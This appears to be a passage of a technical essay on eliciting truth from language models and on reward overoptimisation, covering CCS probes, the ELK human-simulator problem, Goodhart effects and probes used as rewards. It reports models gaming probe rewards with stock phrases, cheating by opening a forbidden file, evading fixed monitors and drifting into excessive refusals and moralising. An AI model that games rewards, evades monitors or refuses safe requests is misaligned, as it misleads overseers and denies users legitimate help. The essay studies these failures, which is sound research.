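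TruthfulQA includes questions that many people get wrong, and the model's labels were almost as useful as the correct ones. However, the training text already contained experts' corrections of these errors, and perhaps the test's own questions. The method might also have found one of the simple rules that pick out many of the test's right answers, since a pattern in how the answers are worded would also make the labels predictable.

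The blog posts are more informative because the correct answers came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves, not from a vote. Five annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model was right 80% of the time. Reading a great deal of text by men and women seems to have taught the model cues that people miss. But this doesn't prove that it corrected errors the annotators shared, because errors that differed from one annotator to the next could also explain a gap this large. A vote of 17 people who were each independently right 60% of the time would be right 80% of the time.

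Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train the assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which had presumably learned from human preferences, so this test too could miss errors that people share.

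Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the model's own labels, and the model's own labels still gave better results. This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong experiments, in which random errors did much less damage than a supervisor's consistent ones. The results probably differ because the consistent errors in those experiments came from a different model. A model would make most of its own mistakes even after learning from correct labels, so it learns little that is new from them, whereas random flips make it harder for the model to tell which concept the labels follow. This helps accuracy, but it also means that the method will not correct errors the model absorbed from its corpus.

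The method also did no better than chance on one task. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but they asked the model only which poem was better. Coherence could not have led the model to this preference, because mentioning the sun has little to do with how people usually judge poems. A developer with an unusual standard has to give the model examples or describe the standard in words.

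### Finding truth by consistency

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a direction in a model's activations without labels for which statements are true. Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong experiments, introduced it with three colleagues in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS relies on truth being consistent, so that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong.

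The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each of them and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the easiest thing to detect would be which word came last. It then fits a probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and makes this loss as small as possible over all the questions:

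$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every statement 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. If the probe gives both texts 0.9, the loss is 1.45.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe that gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when a question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't, has a loss of exactly zero. So does a probe that tracks whether most people would answer yes. A widespread mistake is as consistent as the truth, since a layperson who thinks that people take methotrexate daily will also reject the statement that they don't.

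The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end matched the correct answers in more than half of cases. This choice requires very little information, but someone has to supply it, as with the models of annotator reliability.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Truth may be easier to read from real activations than an arbitrary property is. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. CCS and two simpler methods judged the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. The simpler methods detected the word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Probes that differed only in their random starting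 weights could end up detecting different concepts.

Few real datasets contain anything so artificial, so the next experiment added an opinion to the prompt. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. In a further test on topic classification, the prompt described Alice's position only in general terms, but almost half of the CCS probes still learned it on the questions it applied to.

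These prompts make Alice's opinion unusually prominent. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. But prominence is relative, and people who fit a probe to real data don't know everything that might be more prominent than truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distracting concept before probing for knowledge. It sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, this should remove most of the difference between them. The most prominent remaining feature could still be something other than knowledge.

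### When another concept is more prominent than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods with more realistic distractions. Some methods used no labels. Others used labels only for a much easier task, such as comparing two numbers, in the hope that a probe would learn to detect truth there and still detect it on harder questions. Using easy labels is a natural way to keep out raters' errors, because people rarely misjudge which of two numbers is larger.

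In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options, and the researchers altered one of the two at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt said that a character agreed with the altered solution. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

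The second test used political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for whether it was accurate and an unrelated one for its political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method produced labels that mostly matched it. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods still produced labels that matched political leaning. The exceptions combined many probes, each reading a different direction in the activations. The third test used comments on news articles. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

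Nobody mislabelled anything in these tests, so better raters would not have helped. The model represented the requested concept to some degree, but the method picked out a different one. If a developer used one of these probes to reward a chatbot for accuracy, the chatbot would learn to express certain political views. The model was small and is now old. A larger one may well represent truth more prominently, but it might also represent people's opinions more prominently, since both help to predict text.

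### Truth and what people would call true

The concept hardest to distinguish from truth is what people would accept as true, because the two agree on most statements. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the predicted videos that look good. A sophisticated plan might involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The AI's internal model would then have to represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, though people watching would see nothing wrong.

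Suppose the developers train an additional part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. They want a reporter that translates the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. They could instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two give the same answers whenever people can see what happened. If the people who supply the training answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits those answers better, because it makes the same mistake.

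A probe for truth in medical answers has the same problem. Suppose the model represents both "this is true" and "a layperson would accept this", and the two concepts agree on 950 of 1,000 labelled answers. They differ on the other 50, including the one about methotrexate. The table shows how many labels each concept would mispredict.

| Who labels the 50 answers | Labels that "true" gets wrong | Labels that "a layperson would accept this" gets wrong |
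|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 50 | 0 |
| Nobody; the developer leaves them out | 0 | 0 |
| A pharmacist | 0 | 50 |

If the raters also misclick on 40 of the other 950 answers, every number in the table goes up by 40 and the comparison stays the same. Idiosyncratic errors therefore have little effect on which concept the probe finds, at least with enough labels, but pool-wide errors can determine the concept even when they affect only one label in twenty.

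Methods trained on easy tasks leave out the difficult cases, so truth and a competing concept fit the training data equally well. The probe then finds whichever concept is easier to read from the activations, and the results with Alice and with political leaning suggest that this often won't be truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem in more sophisticated methods that use consistency to search for knowledge, because the model may have learned what many different people believe, and each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own.

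Another approach is to look for signs that a reporter is simulating people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, describes training a reporter that isn't useful for predicting what people will believe. If the reporter is a probe, one could fit a second probe to raters' approval and penalise similarity between the two. But people are right about most things, so knowing the truth helps predict what they believe. A strong penalty would therefore push the first probe away from truth as well.

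The pharmacist's 50 labels are a more direct solution and cost much less than having a pharmacist label everything, but the developer has to know which 50 answers to send. One way to find candidates is to fit one probe to lay raters' labels and another to specialists' labels, then look at the answers on which the probes disagree. This requires specialists who can tell what is true from what people believe, as pharmacists can for methotrexate. In 1981, gastroenterologists would have given the same answer about ulcers as the lay raters, so their labels would not have separated the two.

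## What optimisation does to the errors that remain

Any reward a developer builds will have some errors, and training pushes the model towards the answers that score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward overrates it. The harm therefore depends on which answers the reward overrates and how easily the model can produce them, so two rewards that are wrong equally often can cause very different amounts of harm.

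### Three rewards that are right three times in four

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the simplest kind of optimisation, the model writes $n$ answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers' quality $V$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first reward adds an independent error $X$ with the same distribution, so the score is $U = V + X$. It scores the better of two random answers higher 75% of the time. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so answers that score $u$ have an average quality of $u/2$. As $n$ grows, the average quality of the chosen answer keeps rising, half as fast as its average score.

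The second reward ranks answers perfectly except for the 15% that are confident inventions. These are the worst answers, but the reward ranks them above all the others. It ranks a pair wrongly only when exactly one of the two answers is an invention, which happens 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time, so its accuracy is about the same as the first reward's.

| Answers to choose from | First reward: score of its choice | First reward: quality of its choice | Second reward: chance that its choice is an invention |
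|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 80% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | almost 100% |

Favouring confident answers does much less harm if confidence is unrelated to quality. Suppose half of the answers sound confident, and a third reward ranks all of those above the rest but otherwise ranks by quality. This reward, too, ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Using it to choose the best of 100 answers amounts to choosing the best of about 50, which lowers the expected quality only from 2.51 to 2.25, still higher than with the first reward.

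Training goes further than selection because it changes which answers the model writes. The first reward's errors follow no pattern, so nothing the model learns on one question helps it exploit them on another. Confidently inventing an answer, by contrast, is rewarded on every question, and training can raise the share of answers that do this from 15% to 100%.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent bell-curve errors. Quality rises at a fraction of the score's rate equal to

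$$\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

If $X$ comes from individual raters' mistakes, averaging four independent raters cuts its variance to a quarter, and the fraction rises from 50% to 80%. If all four raters like confident fabrications, averaging their ratings doesn't change the second reward.

### Is an approximate reward good enough?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre asks why a reward with a small, predictable bias would be catastrophic rather than just lose a little value where it is wrong. Wentworth replies that Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, is about "generalization, not approximation". He argues that an approximate reward is fine if it is approximately right everywhere, but that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations.

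The part about approximation is easy to prove. If the score never differs from quality by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$V(\text{chosen}) \ge U(\text{chosen}) - \varepsilon \ge U(\text{best}) - \varepsilon \ge V(\text{best}) - 2\varepsilon$$

so the chosen answer is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, however many there are to choose from.

As a counterexample, Tyre describes deciding at 20 to maximise the number of pages read per day, and then drifting towards lighter books. Light books were already familiar to Tyre, so the measure had hardly failed to generalise to a new case. The second reward supports Tyre's point. Inventions made up 15% of the answers from the start, so raters could have seen plenty of them and approved them all. A reward has to be accurate on the answers that optimisation chooses, whether or not they are new. Wentworth's condition of being right everywhere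 covers both new and familiar answers, but the word "generalization" suggests only new ones.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. Wentworth allows that a reward can sometimes be more wrong about answers that both it and the true standard rate very low. Quality also keeps rising under the first reward, even though that reward isn't approximately right everywhere, since a bell curve has no upper limit. A commenter who had proved theorems on the subject, evidently Thomas Kwa, made a similar point. Another commenter objected to treating a reward as true quality plus an error. If the reward and quality are two unrelated functions, their difference can still be called the error, but it will be large exactly where the reward is highest. Kwa agreed that independence between error and quality is an extremely strong assumption.

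### Errors with heavy tails

Independence is not the only assumption that matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors that are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions of answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed. In that case, some models get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence, while their answers are no better than the original model's.

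For example, suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$. Scores above 1,000 are then one in a billion. A model that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average still rises by at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003. Nearly all answers stay the same, so average quality hardly changes. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an increase of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

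When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. Errors that merely average zero at every level of quality don't guarantee this. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to answers near the average that received large positive errors, so under extreme selection quality ends up no more than one standard deviation above average. Raters who are erratic only about mediocre answers could cause this, although averaging the ratings of more such raters would delay it.

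Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both seemed to have light-tailed scores. Even when they searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, they found none that scored high enough to justify the divergence needed to produce it. They therefore suspect that when optimisation makes real models worse, it is usually because error and quality are not independent.

### Over-optimised reward models

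The classic measurements of this decline come from Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters and labelled pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised answers against the small models. The large model's score, which counted as the truth, first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain followed

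$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

The fall happened because the small models hadn't learned the large model's standard well enough. Raters' mistakes can't have caused it, because the labels always favoured the answer that the large model scored higher. Independent bell-curve noise can't produce such a fall either. Any reward model trained on limited data can have this kind of learning error as well as its raters' errors. Larger reward models and more data reduced the learning errors.

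*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much additional data helps, using a model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. By that formula alone, doubling the gain means raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The trend held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse 33.6% of the labels, though they suspect that noisy labels require more data before the pattern becomes clear.

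In both experiments, the large model's score counts as true quality. Real raters share mistakes, so true quality could start to fall while the measured score was still rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern when the language model learns from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

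### A near-perfect probe as the reward

A probe that outputs a probability can't give a score above 1, which rules out heavy tails. It can still confuse quality with something easier to produce, as a Stanford student project showed. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The probe read a model with half a billion parameters and gave a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect one 98% of the time. Using it to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

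When the probe's output became the whole reward, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from a weaker model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%, and the model learned to open with phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step". Correct solutions in the probe's training examples had tended to use this style. After the second run, every solution contained at least three kinds of these stock phrases, compared with 15% of solutions from a model trained on correctness, and the phrases were no longer closely related to whether a solution was correct. One solution gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, when the target was 25.

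Style and correctness are still correlated among 16 ordinary solutions, so the probe's scores are a good way to choose between them, but training breaks this correlation. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the arithmetic prevented the collapse, because a wrong solution could then score at most 0.1. However, a developer who has an exact check has much less need for a probe.

### Scoring with a frozen copy

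The frozen copy that Prasad and colleagues used stops a model from raising its score by changing its activations while writing much the same text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) also uses a frozen copy, but reports that an accurate, well-calibrated probe can still fail as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes.

Yeung and Ramaswamy call their scoring model frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest version of the trained model in each round, so they didn't have the protection a frozen model gives. A copy that was never updated would probably have rewarded the stock phrases too, since those are in the text.

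Results without a frozen copy vary. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Cundy and Gleave in which training against lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models quickly learned to evade probes that stayed fixed while the models changed. Refitting the probes after every update did make the models less harmful. (One of them answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish".)

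The strongest comparison comes from Goodfire, where Fel, Kowal and colleagues trained two chatbots that readily complied with harmful requests (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). The table gives results for the one based on Mistral 7B. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how often the original probe still scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one.

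| Training | Harmfulness | Original probe still right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 87% |
| Directly adjusting the activations that a refitted probe reads | 0.16 | 64% |
| Reward read from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 84% |

The two chatbots trained with the frozen copy refused more safe requests, 14% to 20% compared with 2% to 10% for the direct method. With much longer training, their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the reward scored as harmless. A frozen copy prevents the model from changing the measurement, but training can still push the model towards text that the probe overrates.

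Fel and colleagues also used a version of Countdown in which the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. Ordinary training raised cheating from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's cheating score from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, and the models went on to solve 96% to 98% of problems honestly. This penalty probably worked where the Stanford reward collapsed because the reward still depended on reaching the target, so stock phrases would have earned nothing. The probe also had to detect only one kind of misbehaviour.

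The type of probe also matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models easily evaded simple probes as their responses grew longer during training, and it uses a more elaborate design to avoid this.

### The errors a trained model can exploit

Idiosyncratic errors give a model little to exploit under either reward, provided there are enough labels. They mostly slow improvement down.

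Errors shared by the whole rater pool are the main weakness of a reward model trained on labels, especially errors that apply to every subject. If raters like confident answers and headings, a model can raise its score on every subject by learning that one style. Approval of daily methotrexate is just as wrong, but a model can exploit it only when someone asks about the drug. A reward read from a frozen copy of the model removes both opportunities if its probe tracks truth. If the probe tracks what a layperson would accept, the model can exploit both errors again, along with errors that no rater made, such as the Stanford probe's higher scores for stock phrases.

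Neither reward corrects errors shared across the training text, and a reward read from a frozen copy of the model would keep a mistake like the one about ulcers throughout training. An open question, such as how to stay healthy, gives the model more room to exploit such mistakes, because it can choose which claims to make. Training would then favour the claims that the text treats as most certain, including false ones.
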